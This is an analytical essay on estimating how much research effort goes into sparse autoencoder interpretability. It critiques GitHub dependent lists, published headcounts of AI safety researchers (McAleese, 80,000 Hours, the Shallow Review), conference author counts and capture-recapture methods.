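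4. Match commit authors to researchers, merge accounts that belong to the same person and remove bots.
5. Count the months in which each person made at least one commit to SAE code, then multiply by an assumed share of working time.

#### Checking the list of dependents

GitHub's list of dependents needs checking before anyone filters it. Bifolco, Nocera and colleagues (2024), in *On the Accuracy of GitHub's Dependency Graph*, tested it on a random sample of 338 Python projects from April 2023. For each of the 307,369 dependents GitHub listed for these projects, they opened the dependent's page and checked whether its dependencies included the project. The check failed in 29% of cases.

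The failure rate for a small research library could be quite different, because a few very popular projects dominate the 29%. The median project with any dependents had 48 dependents, but one had 97,074, almost a third of the total. The data are also more than three years old, and GitHub had already fixed some of the errors when the researchers looked again five months later.

Bifolco and colleagues suspect that when a repository stops depending on a package, GitHub sometimes deletes the link between them on only one side. A listed dependent that no longer declares SAELens may therefore be a former user whose old commits are useful for the estimate, so it is better to check the history of the repository's manifest than to delete the entry.

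GitHub was much better at reading the manifests themselves. In the graph, 96% of the packages that the Python projects declared had a matching entry. GitHub's list is therefore a reasonable source of candidates, as long as the estimator confirms each dependency in the repository itself.

#### Choosing the filters

Filters from software research do not suit research code. To exclude personal projects, Bifolco and colleagues kept only repositories with at least 100 stars, 100 commits and one fork, and with a commit in the past month. SAELens had 53 stars in June 2024, so this filter would have excluded it. Code for a single paper might have five stars and twenty commits, and its owners normally stop changing it once the paper is out, so requiring recent activity would exclude finished SAE projects.

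Two of their filters do transfer. They excluded forks, and they read each project's description to exclude books, tutorials and student assignments. Forks need some care, though, because people often fork a library to change it. One library for training SAEs on vision models began as a fork of a fork of Joseph Bloom's code. The filter can drop forks with no commits of their own, but it should keep a fork with a month of new work.

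An abandoned test is harder to define. A workable rule is to drop a repository if all its commits fall on one or two days and no paper or post links to it. This omits at most a few person-days per repository, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the share of their time researchers spent on the work.

#### Matching authors and counting months

A commit records a name and email address that the author entered in their own settings, so the same person may appear under a university address, a private address and a nickname. One researcher is listed on papers as both Logan Riggs and Logan Smith, and he could have a third name on GitHub. Links from profiles to papers help identify people. If an account still can't be identified, the estimator can keep it as an unnamed person, who adds to the person-months but can't be matched against other lists.

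Code repositories date work better than the other records do. A repository's history shows the day someone added SAELens to the manifest, the day they removed it, and the work in between. If Logan Smith kept his code in a public repository, for example, its commits should show the month he switched to SAEs, which his grant entries do not.

Lock files help date a project when its commit history is missing, as happens when someone uploads the finished project all at once. SAELens 6.20.0 came out on 27 October 2025, so a project with that version in its lock file cannot have installed it earlier.

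Counting months is more robust than counting commits because developers divide their work into commits differently. The release notes for SAELens 6.20.0 list more than ten smaller changes under a single new feature, including one that the developers added and then reverted. The public history shows one commit if they merged these changes and more than ten if they kept them separate, but the work falls in the same month or two either way.

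Gaps between commits make the number of active months uncertain. Someone who commits SAE code in January, February and June was active for three months if only months with commits count, or six if the gap counts too. If they spent between 20% and 100% of their time on the work, that gives 0.6 to 6 person-months. Commits cannot narrow that share much, but the number of months with commits and the full span from first to last are sensible limits for the number of active months.

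### A small sample

Eight real repositories show how quickly the filters work. Six come from GitHub's "transformerlens" topic page as of April 2026, which lists projects tagged by their owners. The other two appeared in June 2024 on Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage* page for tuned-lens, a package for tracing how a model builds up its prediction layer by layer. That page gives a count of one dependent repository but lists two.

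| Step | Repositories left | What the step removes |
|---|---|---|
| All listed | 8 | – |
| Drop forks | 7 | A renamed fork of TransformerLens for research on consciousness |
| Drop coursework | 6 | A repository that seems to hold two numbered assignments |
| Keep SAE work, by description | 0 | All six |

The six repositories that pass the first two filters include a tool for finding neurons associated with hallucinations, a study of how a language model handles "greater than", and a library based on TransformerLens but written for a different framework, which might not import TransformerLens. None of the six one-line descriptions mentions SAEs, but a project can use SAEs without saying so there, so an estimator would search the code before dropping any of them. Eight repositories are too few to estimate what share would pass all the filters, but the sample suggests that a list of TransformerLens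 users is a poor place to look for SAE researchers and that the search should start from SAELens.

Both lists lack commit histories, so they cannot show whether any of the six was an abandoned test or how many people worked on it. The owner of one tuned-lens repository describes it as a non-functional copy of unfinished code for an upcoming paper, so its commits may show only when the owner uploaded the copy. However, its folder names date two experiments to 6 and 7 November 2023. The repository appeared in the index because the owner had also uploaded log files from these experiments, each listing the packages on the computer. By the month rule this counts as one active month, although the evidence covers two days and shows only that tuned-lens was installed, not that the experiments used it.

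### What code records miss or miscount

Many researchers work in notebooks, documents that mix code with results, and a notebook often has no manifest. The SAELens tutorials, for example, open in Colab, Google's service for running notebooks in a browser. Someone who adapts a tutorial there may reinstall SAELens in every session without ever creating a repository, which raises the package's download count but adds no dependents.

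Even established projects often lack the dependency files that GitHub reads best. Bifolco and colleagues found one of four recommended types of manifest or lock file in only 2,948 of 4,876 active Python projects (60%). The others may list their dependencies in another format or not at all. Smaller research repositories probably have these files less often, since there is less reason to keep them tidy.

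Some projects use a library optionally and never list it in a manifest. For example, the instructions for dictionary-learning, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, explain how to load SAEs that other people trained with SAELens, but users must install SAELens themselves. The code search in step 1 would find such a project if its own code imports SAELens, but a list of dependents might miss it.

Copied code causes both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher who pastes a few hundred lines from SAELens into a new project does SAE research with no visible link to the library. A code search also finds personal copies of the entire library. One copy, with a single star, keeps the original citation, Bloom and Chanin (2024), *SAELens*, so a script that took authors from the citation instructions would credit them with a project that is not theirs.

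Private code is the largest gap in these records, because most day-to-day SAE work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI never reaches a public repository. When a company does release code, it may do so in a single commit under one account. As in grant databases, a researcher who joins a company can seem to have stopped working on SAEs.

An estimator can partly measure the coverage of GitHub's dependents list by starting from papers. TransformerLens' *Gallery* lists research that involved the library. If 12 of 20 papers on such a list have a repository among the dependents, coverage is about 60% for that kind of work. Maintainers are more likely to know about prominent projects, so the figure would probably be too high for small ones, and it doesn't measure coverage of unpublished company code.

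AI agents now affect all of these counts. One of the smaller changes in SAELens 6.20.0 is described as "clauded temporal SAE integration", which presumably means that a developer had Claude write it. The change appears in the history under a person's account, and the month still counts as active, but the person may have spent an hour on work that would once have taken a week. The lower end of the range for share of time is therefore more plausible for 2025 and 2026 than for 2023.

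Agents can also install packages without a researcher choosing them. Nous Research's *SAELens* is a set of instructions for AI agents on installing and running the library. An agent that follows them ten times in one afternoon could add ten downloads, and if it saves its work to GitHub, it could also create a new dependent repository. Some of these repositories will look like research code, with a tidy description and a manifest. Step 4 is the best protection because it requires a human author whom the estimator can find elsewhere.

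## How reliable counts of technical AI safety researchers are

A list of people who worked on SAEs can be used to estimate the amount of work done on them, but calculating that work's share of the field also requires a headcount base, which is a count of all researchers in the field. Some people instead guess a research line's share and multiply it by the base to estimate the line's size without looking up any names. Errors in the base carry over into both estimates, and published totals for AI safety range from about 600 people to several thousand.

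### Stephen McAleese's counts

The most detailed public counts list organisations with a staff estimate for each. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) lists groups doing technical work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI and adds up their FTEs. McAleese trusted organisations' own staff pages most, then answers from people who worked there, then counts of authors on publications, and LinkedIn least.

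The total was 277, which he rounded to 300. The rows' lower bounds add up to 99 and their upper bounds to 558. That range is probably too wide, because it assumes that every row is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the gaps between estimates and bounds would combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, giving a range of roughly 200 to 375. The errors aren't fully independent, since the same person made every guess, so a reasonable range lies somewhere between the two.

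The largest row, "Other", covered 80 independent researchers, students and people in training programmes. An earlier version had a row for authors on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety research, and a reader pointed out that about half the people who wrote that year's top posts already worked at listed organisations. McAleese then checked six months of authors by hand and arrived at the figure of 80.

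The next count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), estimates about 600 technical FTEs at 70 organisations, growing 21% a year, and another 500 FTEs in governance, policy and advocacy. McAleese found organisations with Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes a report, and with data from Ryan Kidd of MATS. He then looked at the organisations' websites, LinkedIn and their publications, and described the final figure for each as an intuitive guess. Unlike the 2022 table, the new one has no ranges.

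#### The forecast and the growth rate

McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. He first counted 620 and later corrected this to 604, so the forecast was 20% to 22% too low. That seems a decent result for three years, but it is weak evidence about the accuracy of either count. His fitted curve gave about 200 FTEs for 2022, well below the 277 in his own table. Starting from 277 and applying the model's 28% annual growth rate gives 581 for 2025, within 4% of the corrected count.

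Part of the growth between the two counts also comes from better searching. The 2025 list includes groups that existed in 2022 but were missing from the older table, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20 FTEs.

The growth rate depends on an odd assumption in the 2025 model, which gives each organisation its present size for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in 2010. The model has about 50 people in the field in 2015, but a reader who remembered the field then thought it had at most 30, and McAleese agreed that the model was too high. Inflated early counts make growth look slower. Adding up the 2025 sizes of the organisations that existed in 2022 gives 386 FTEs for that year, but McAleese counted 277 at the time. Growth to 604 FTEs in 2025 is 16% a year from 386 and 30% a year from 277.

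McAleese doesn't seem to have published a 2026 edition. Projecting the 2025 count of 604 forward by one year gives about 700 at 16% growth and about 785 at 30%. The SAE estimate covers the year to November 2025, so using the 2025 count unchanged is simpler.

### Adding up the 2025 table

Anyone can check McAleese's table by adding up its rows. The first version listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. When a reader asked whether this was intentional, McAleese said it was a mistake and replaced both rows with a single row of 30 FTEs.

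| Step | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|
| Total printed under the first version | 645 |
| Rows of the first version, added up | 649 |
| With Apart Research once, at 30 | 629 |
| Without three organisations that closed in 2024 | 604 |

The corrected text has the right totals, 629 and 604, but the last line of the table still gives a total of 645 and a count of 70 organisations, although the table now has 69 rows. These errors change the total by at most 7%. A script that copied the last line would use a figure that includes Apart's duplicate entry and three closed organisations.

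The guesses in individual rows matter more. Of the 69 figures, 33 are multiples of five, more than twice as many as one would expect if McAleese had counted people. The five largest rows (the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the evaluation group METR, Google DeepMind and Apart) make up 30% of the active total, so a large error in any of them would noticeably change the total.

#### Company rows

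McAleese's table has 40 FTEs for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind, 15 for OpenAI and 5 for Meta. One reader was surprised at how small the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures were, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Google DeepMind's own range in August 2024 was 30 to 50, so McAleese's figure is at the bottom of that range, which was already a year old. He replied that he had counted teams working full time on safety or interpretability, and that he could be underestimating companies that had grown quickly. He also thought that many employees who sometimes work on safety might add up to a significant number of FTEs.

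The four companies add up to 90 FTEs, or 15% of the total. If each company's true count were three times its estimate, the total would rise by about 30%, from 604 to 784. Checking this would require the companies' internal records.

McAleese also put each organisation in a single category, and he placed all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability. Anthropic has several other safety teams, so either the 40 are only its interpretability researchers and the table leaves out the rest of its safety staff, or they are all its safety staff and the interpretability total is too high.

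#### Rows that are not research teams

Some rows probably describe people who support research instead of doing it. The table lists 20 FTEs for MATS, 18 for Constellation and 10 for the London Initiative for AI Safety, which runs an office and training programmes. Together these make up 48 FTEs, or 8% of the total. The 20 FTEs for MATS can't be its fellows, because its two cohorts in the year to November 2025 had about 180 fellows, and ten weeks of full-time work from each comes to about 35 FTEs over a year, before counting extensions. If the 20 are staff, most of the fellows' research time is missing from the table.

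The table is most useful for small research organisations. It lists 8 FTEs for Timaeus, whose $1,557,000 in grants would pay for 6 or 7 person-years at a middle estimate of costs. That money would last the group about ten months if it had no other income.

### People outside the listed organisations

A reader who works on technical safety at a university objected more broadly that McAleese had estimated the number of people working at AI safety organisations, which is a different and smaller group than the people working on AI safety. Many academics do safety research without describing their group as a safety group. The reader accepted that the estimate also includes some staff of safety organisations who do other work, but he expected the people it misses to outnumber them.

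McAleese agreed and gave the example of a researcher who thinks of themselves as working on language models and splits their time between ordinary evaluation and new alignment methods. The table would miss that person. The reader replied that it would also miss people who work on safety full time but aren't in an organisation that mentions safety in its description, and suggested Chinese research institutes as a good place to look. Only one row in the technical table, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, is clearly at a Chinese institution.

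Counts can also be too high. McAleese's non-technical table lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre. Someone who works there said the figure covered a very broad range of work on AI and society, and guessed that a quarter of it was relevant to governing advanced AI, which would be about 6 FTEs.

The 2025 table also has no "Other" row, which used to count some of the missing people. Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, who each have their own row, are the only independent researchers still listed. John Wentworth, whom McAleese named as an example of an "Other" researcher in 2022, isn't there. The 80 people in the 2022 "Other" row were equal to 41% of everyone at the listed organisations. If the proportion were the same in 2025, the total would be about 850.

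Another reader reached a similar figure from the history of revisions. McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising, as they would if he kept discovering people who had been in the field for years. If that explained all the revisions, the true 2025 total would be 50% to 100% above his count, or roughly 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that he had found more organisations but had also changed the model for past years, which by itself raises the early figures. Some of the increase therefore doesn't come from missing people, and the reader's upper figure is probably too high. Still, the two calculations suggest that around 1,000 is a more realistic base for 2025 than 600.

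### Rival totals

In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) raised the estimate published by 80,000 Hours, the careers non-profit, from 300 to 400 FTEs, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. Hilton thought about three-quarters of these people did technical research, or about 300 FTEs. That matches McAleese's count from a few months earlier, but both drew on much the same public knowledge of the field, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

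80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives a newer and far higher estimate of "only a few thousand people" focused on the most important challenges from AI. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader who asked that he was "pretty confident" that the number working on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, was in the thousands and not the tens of thousands. He based this on knowing the organisations. He also said that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a forecaster but had not published them.

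| Estimate | Date | People | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | September 2022 | 277 (99 to 558) | Technical researchers |
| Hilton | January 2023 | 400 (200 to 1,000) | Everyone working directly on existential risk from AI |
| McAleese | September 2025 | 604 | Technical staff at listed organisations |
| 80,000 Hours | No date | A few thousand | People focused on the most important challenges from AI |
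| Todd | No date | Thousands | People working on misalignment |

Most of the gap between 604 and the last two rows could be a difference in scope. The important challenges in the 80,000 Hours estimate include the use of AI to seize power, which is largely a policy matter. Adding McAleese's 500 non-technical FTEs to his 604 gives about 1,100. Raising that total by 50% to 100%, the size of the undercount his reader suggested, gives 1,650 to 2,200, which is close to a few thousand. A loose estimate may also count someone who spends part of their time on a topic as a whole person.

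Todd's figure is harder to explain this way because it covers only misalignment. In 2022 he put the number of safety researchers at about 100, based on roughly ten groups of ten. The field has grown since then, but none of McAleese's growth rates would make it ten times larger. Todd is probably now using a broader definition of a safety researcher. Without a list of organisations behind the estimate, nobody else can check which people he added.

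### The Shallow Review's bands

The Shallow Review counts researchers by research agenda instead of by organisation, so it has a direct figure for SAEs. In the 2025 edition, the reviewers divided the field into about 70 agendas and gave many of them a rough number of FTEs, usually as a range, such as 50 to 100 for sparse coding.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety describes how its reviewers found papers, but not how they estimated FTEs. They put most of their effort into finding papers. They collected about 3,300 candidate links, including all papers by about 120 safety researchers, filtered them with a language model, then went through the rest by hand and kept about 800. Ten friends read the draft, and the reviewers then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, including the summary, names and papers, so the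 FTE bands are probably quick judgements.

#### How far a band can be off

A researcher put his own theory agenda at 2 FTE in 2024. That is within the review's band of 1 to 10, but the middle of the band, 5.5, is almost three times his figure. McAleese's table gives his group, Dovetail Research, 5 FTEs for 2025. The group may have grown since 2024, but McAleese's growth model assumes a constant size since 2022, so it would put the group at 5 in 2024 as well.

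The possible error is smaller for the SAE band, because its ends differ by a factor of two rather than ten. The narrower range isn't evidence of accuracy, though, since the true value could lie outside it.

A member of AE Studio pointed out that the company's entry in the 2025 edition also had made-up titles for all three of its outputs, though the links were correct. The entry's only critique had a placeholder link. He suspected that a language model had produced these errors, and he didn't know how many other entries had the same problem. The reviewers had said that they gave language models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely, but they missed these errors.

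False titles don't change an FTE band directly, but they matter to anyone who uses an entry's list of papers to find authors, as a bottom-up estimate for SAEs has to. The links were right, so an estimator can open each one and copy the authors from the paper itself.

#### Adding the bands together

Adding up the bands doesn't give a headcount, because the same person can be listed under more than one agenda. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, for example, is listed under sparse coding, comparing model versions, steering a model's personality, and training models to report on their own internals.

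Adding the bands still shows how much overlap there must be. The 63 agendas with a figure add up to about 1,140 to 2,870 FTEs, counting "100+" as 100. That excludes the ordinary training that makes models follow instructions, which the reviewers put at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". McAleese's 604 is about half the lower sum and a fifth of the upper one.

### Why the interpretability totals differ

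The mismatch is worse for a research line within interpretability. McAleese's table lists ten organisations under interpretability, with 122 FTEs in total. The Shallow Review has 14 interpretability agendas, whose FTE ranges add up to 384 to 934, or 3 to 8 times as many.

Interpretability is 20% of McAleese's active total (122 of 604 FTEs), compared with about a third of the Shallow Review's bands. Some of this difference comes from how he assigned categories. He put Google DeepMind under miscellaneous research, OpenAI under language model safety and the UK AI Security Institute under evaluations, so their interpretability researchers don't count towards the 122. If interpretability were a third of his total, it would have about 200 FTEs, or 80 more. The organisations he filed elsewhere could supply a good part of those 80, but only if they do a lot of interpretability.

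The Shallow Review's section is also broader. It includes work on how individual training examples affect a model, lie detectors, steering a model by changing its activations, and comparisons with human learning. McAleese would probably have put many of these researchers under another heading. For example, he put Cadenza Labs, one of the groups behind the lie detectors, under language model safety.

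The entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" also seem to be partly duplicated. Both give a range of 30 to 60, and their lists of people begin with the same seven names in the same order. These include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who are both unlikely to spend much of their week on interpretability. Either the same group of people appears under both headings, or someone copied the list.

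The next table removes these differences one at a time. Its last step relies on a guess that the average interpretability researcher appears in two of the remaining agendas.

| Step | Lower sum | Upper sum |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 interpretability agendas | 384 | 934 |
| Without one of the two entries that share names | 354 | 874 |
| Without the four topics that McAleese would probably file elsewhere | 290 | 660 |
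| If each person appears in two agendas | 145 | 330 |

The result overlaps with the range of 122 to 200 in McAleese's table. Academics plausibly account for the remaining difference at the upper end. The Shallow Review lists "various academic groups" as funding or running several of these agendas, while McAleese lists only a few university groups under interpretability, such as David Bau's (12 FTEs) and Max Tegmark's (5).

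None of this is by itself a reason to lower the SAE band. Overlap inflates a total across agendas, but the band for one agenda is too high only if the reviewers counted people who split their time as working on SAEs full time. That could easily have happened in a two-hour entry, and the review provides no way to rule it out.

The comparison shows that the two sources can't be freely combined. Dividing the Shallow Review's 50 to 100 by McAleese's 122 would make SAEs 41% to 82% of interpretability. Even 41% is hard to believe, because the ten organisations behind the 122 include Timaeus, which works on learning theory, and several groups with other main interests.

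### Counting authors

Counting everyone who has written a safety paper includes academics who don't belong to a safety organisation. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept a paper if it matched at least one of 216 keywords and a language model then judged it relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

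That is over thirty times McAleese's total, but nearly half of the papers are about AI ethics, such as fairness and accountability. The researchers called an author "pure safety" if none of their papers in the collection matched an ethics keyword. Of the 9,634 such authors, only 1,233 had two or more papers.

Neither number is a good count of regular safety researchers. The 9,634 include everyone listed as an author on even one paper in six years. The 1,233 leave out too many people, because the more papers someone writes, the more likely it is that one of them mentions fairness or bias. Another 2,328 authors with two or more papers were put in a mixed group, either for reasons like this or because they really work on both safety and fairness or bias. The number of authors with repeated safety work is therefore between 1,233 and 3,561.

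#### Why authors are not FTEs

An author count is cumulative, like the number of contributors to a code library, and it doesn't include the time anyone spent. The average FTE over a period is

average FTE = authors × months of work per author ÷ months in the period

If the 9,634 pure safety authors each worked two months on safety over the six years, they would average 268 FTEs. If each worked six months, they would average 803. Both are believable, and McAleese's 604 lies between them. Because the field grew, the figure for 2025 alone would be higher than the six-year average.

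No single number of months can be right for everyone, since authors differ so much in output. McAleese had described this in 2022 with Lotka's law, a rule of thumb for how many people publish how much:

*Y* = *C* ÷ *X*ⁿ

Lotka's law estimates the number of people who have published *X* items as *Y* = *C*/*X*ⁿ, where *C* is the number who have published exactly one and *n* is usually about 2. On the Alignment Forum, an *n* of 2.3 fitted best. With about 80 people who had posted once in six months, the law predicts 16 with two posts and 6 with three. When *n* is 2.3, about 70% of all authors would have a single item, compared with 78% in Roytburg and Miller's collection.

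Many authors with a single paper are probably students who moved to another subject, or specialists who helped with one experiment. If each were counted as a full-time researcher, they would dominate the total, even though other people do most of the research.

Author counts also miss people. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because they have not passed peer review, and the 2025 proceedings of two of the largest conferences were not yet available. Their collection would also exclude Google DeepMind's post on its disappointing SAE results and company research that never went to a conference. This is a serious gap for SAEs, because much of the discussion happened in posts.

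#### The effect of the definition

The definition of safety changes a paper count almost as much as the definition of a researcher changes a headcount. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same years as the earlier collection. It used a narrower definition of safety, which covered aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put most work on making ordinary models robust or explainable in a separate class. It counted 2,182 safety papers, compared with 2,874 pure safety papers in the earlier collection, even though it had complete proceedings for 2025.

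The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or about 107% a year, far faster than any estimate of growth in FTEs. Conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers overall in 2025 as in 2020, and language models became a standard research subject, so paper counts would have risen even if few people had switched to safety. Scaling a 2022 headcount by the growth in papers would therefore give a total that is far too high.

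Interpretability made up 761 (35%) of the 2,182 papers in Silva's classification. That is close to its share of the Shallow Review's bands and well above its 20% share of McAleese's table. Paper counts are a poor measure of effort, and Silva's classification included interpretability of small toy models regardless of why they were studied. Still, the 35% share is some evidence that McAleese understates interpretability by assigning each organisation a single category.

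### What the choice of base does to the SAE estimate

Three ways of counting cover most of the range of estimates. McAleese counts about 600 researchers. Adding independent researchers and overlooked groups brings the total to about 1,000. A loose definition that includes many academics, as Todd's seems to, might give 3,000, which is also close to the sum of the upper ends of the Shallow Review's bands.

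Estimating the size of a research line from a total count also requires the line's share of that total. The Shallow Review gives three rough values for the SAE share. The lower end of the SAE band is 4.4% of the sum of all the bands' lower ends, the upper end is 3.5% of the sum of their upper ends, and the SAE entry's 44 outputs are 5.5% of the review's roughly 800 links. The table uses 3.5% to 5.5%.

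| Base (FTE) | Share of the field if SAEs have 50 to 100 FTE | Size of the SAE line if its share is 3.5% to 5.5% | Person-months in one year at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 8% to 17% | 21 to 33 FTE | 250 to 400 |
| 1,000 | 5% to 10% | 35 to 55 FTE | 420 to 660 |
| 3,000 | 1.7% to 3.3% | 105 to 165 FTE | 1,260 to 1,980 |

Estimates of the research line's size range from 21 to 165 FTE, a factor of eight. Uncertainty in the count of technical AI safety researchers accounts for a factor of five, and uncertainty in the share of them assigned to the line for only 1.6. A better estimate of the share would therefore help little while the count stays this uncertain.

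The middle row is the most defensible for 2025, but nobody has checked whether its share and base cover the same people. The share comes from a review that includes academics and counts some people several times, while the base comes from a list of organisations that leaves most academics out. The second column has the same mismatch. Its SAE figure includes people whom the 600 excludes, so it doesn't show that one safety researcher in six works on SAEs.

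An estimator can answer several common questions without knowing the total number of researchers in the field. The number of person-months spent on SAEs is a sum over named people. Comparing two lines in the same source doesn't require the total either. The Shallow Review lists 50 to 100 FTE for sparse coding and 100 to 200 for reverse engineering (working out step by step what a network computes), so reverse engineering is about twice as large, as long as the reviewers judged both in the same way.

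Growth within one research line can also be measured without a reliable count of all technical AI safety researchers. The number of MATS fellows on SAE papers rose from 1 to 6 to 16 over three cohorts. That increase is the same whether the field has 600 researchers or 3,000. A funder considering paying three more people to work on SAEs mainly needs to know whether they would join 20 others or 150.

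Claims about balance, such as whether the field puts too much effort into one method, need a total number of researchers as a base. They should state which total they use and whether it would include the people counted in the numerator. For SAEs in 2025, "about 5% to 10% of technical safety researchers" is reasonable with a base of 1,000, and "a sixth" is not, although both follow from published numbers.

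## An estimate for sparse autoencoder research, step by step

This estimate covers December 2024 to November 2025, the same period for which the Shallow Review gives 50 to 100 FTEs for SAEs. The total is about 400 person-months (34 FTE), or about 600 (50 FTE) if Anthropic's interpretability researchers spent half their time on SAEs. Allowing for errors in every assumption, the plausible range is roughly 140 to 1,070 person-months.

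### Step 1: Count the people on the paper list

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives the full author list for each output on its sparse coding page. A hand count of the page finds 43 papers and posts, but Arb Research gives 44 in its post of the same review, so one entry may have been lost or repeated.

Two of the 43 papers, the one on matrix factorisation and Patrick Leask's alternative to SAEs, fail the inclusion rule. The other 41 stay in, judged mostly by their titles. With more time, an estimator would read each abstract and might drop one or two more, such as the paper on topological data analysis.

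| | All outputs on the page | Outputs that pass the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 43 | 41 |
| Author slots | 230 | 224 |
| Different people | 162 | 161 |
| People with one output | 129 | 131 |
| Different first authors | 36 | 35 |
| Outputs with Neel Nanda as an author | 12 | 11 |

An author slot is one name on one output, so someone with three papers fills three slots. Dropping the two outputs removes only one person, because everyone else listed on them has another paper on the page.

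Author slots are a poor measure of time. Nanda has eleven, mostly as last author. At the MATS mentors' average of 3 hours a week per fellow, eleven papers of 16 weeks each would take him 528 hours, or about 3 person-months.

The length of the author list for *Circuit Tracing* is also misleading, because Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) mark only eight of the 27 authors as core contributors. If those eight worked full time for six months and the other 19 gave a fifth of their time over the same period, the total would be about 71 person-months. If all 27 had worked on it full time for a year, the total would be 324, more than half of the 600 at the lower end of the public band.

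Publication dates also lag behind the work. The page includes a paper on using SAEs to erase concepts from a model, which *SynthSAEBench* (2026) cites as a preprint from November 2024, so most of the work on that paper must have been done before the period began. SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, came out as a paper in March 2025, but *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) cites a 2024 web release of it, accessed on 17 January 2025.

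The opposite error occurs at the end of the period. *SynthSAEBench* appeared in February 2026, so some work on it probably took place in 2025 but is missing from the page. If the amount of SAE research was steady, the two errors would roughly cancel. If it fell during 2025, as Google DeepMind's change of direction suggests, the page includes more work from before 2025 than it omits from the end of the year.

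The count also depends on the definition of sparse autoencoder research. Three outputs are mainly about transcoders or crosscoders, judging by their titles and by what *Circuit Tracing* does. Excluding them lowers the count from 161 people to 131. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (*Estimating Idea Production*, 2024) warn that a narrow measure of research input can grow far faster than a broad one when a field is new, because it starts from a lower base. Comparisons with estimates for other years should therefore use the same definition.

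### Step 2: Match the names with other lists

Matching shows whether a person on a grant, fellowship or code list is already among the 161. It can also date some of their work.

The first errors come from how the page lists names. Callum McDougall appears under three spellings and Mona Diab appears with and without a middle initial, so a script that treated each spelling as a new person would count 165 people instead of 162. One author is listed only by an online handle, "rrenaud". Bilal Chughtai's surname is missing a letter, so an exact search for it would not find him.

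Matching on surnames alone causes the opposite error. It would merge Luke Marks with Samuel Marks, Adam Pearce with Michael Pearce, and Brian Chen with Matthew Chen. It would also credit Logan Smith's LTFF grants to Virginia Smith, who co-wrote three papers on the page. Logan Smith does not appear there, either under that name or as Logan Riggs.

The lists from earlier sections produce several good matches:

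- Hoagy Cunningham had an LTFF grant for SAE work in 2023 and is now among the authors of *Circuit Tracing*, so he seems to be one of the grantees whom Anthropic later hired.
- Bart Bussmann, another former LTFF grantee, has three papers on the page.
- Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges and David Chanin all wrote code for SAELens, and all three are authors of SAEBench.

Aidan Ewart and Logan Smith, who wrote the 2023 SAE paper with Cunningham, have no match. The records don't show whether they moved to other methods or did SAE work in 2025 that the reviewers did not find.

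An old record, such as Cunningham's grant from October 2023, does not show how a researcher spent 2025. The only records that could show months worked in the period are commit histories and records of the two MATS cohorts, but MATS does not publish the projects of the summer 2025 cohort.

The estimator can remove accents and middle names, match on full names, then look for a second fact that agrees, such as a shared co-author, mentor or employer. Matches without a second fact go into a "possible" group. The estimator can run the next step with and without this group to see how much it changes the result.

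### Step 3: Estimate who is missing

The review lists some SAE work outside its sparse coding page. Arb Research puts two more crosscoder studies under the comparison of model versions and *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) among Anthropic's own outputs. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship led that project with Decode Research, and it counts as SAE work under the rule because the method relies on transcoders. None of this work adds a name to the sparse coding page.

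Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many people are on neither. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second group and check what share is marked. If half of the second group is marked, the first catch probably included about half of the population.

Chapman's version of the formula is

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1

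where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists, *m* is the number of names on both, and *N* is the estimated total. The added ones reduce a bias in small samples and keep the formula from dividing by zero.

If two lists of 120 and 60 people share 30 names, the formula gives 121 × 61 ÷ 31 − 1, or about 237 people. The lists contain 150 different people, so about 87 are on neither.

#### What can go wrong

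*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* introduces a free web tool for the calculation. It gives four assumptions behind the two-list version, none of which fits researcher counts well: the population doesn't change between the lists, nobody loses their identifying mark, being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, and everyone is equally likely to be on a list.

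People take up and drop methods, so both lists should come from the same twelve months. Comparing the 2025 page with the 2024 MATS fellows would count everyone who left SAE research in between as someone the page missed, making the total too high.

Names serve as the marks, so matching errors distort the total. *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, which counted deaths in Yemen from several people's lists, describes the problem. Mistaking one person on two lists for two people makes the estimate too high, and mistaking two people for one makes it too low. In the illustration, missing five of the 30 matches raises the total from 237 to 283, and making five false matches lowers it to 204.

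The assumption that the lists are independent fails most seriously here, because someone who publishes often is more likely to have a public repository, a fellowship and a grant. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* explains that when people on one list are more likely to be on the other, the method underestimates the number of people on neither.

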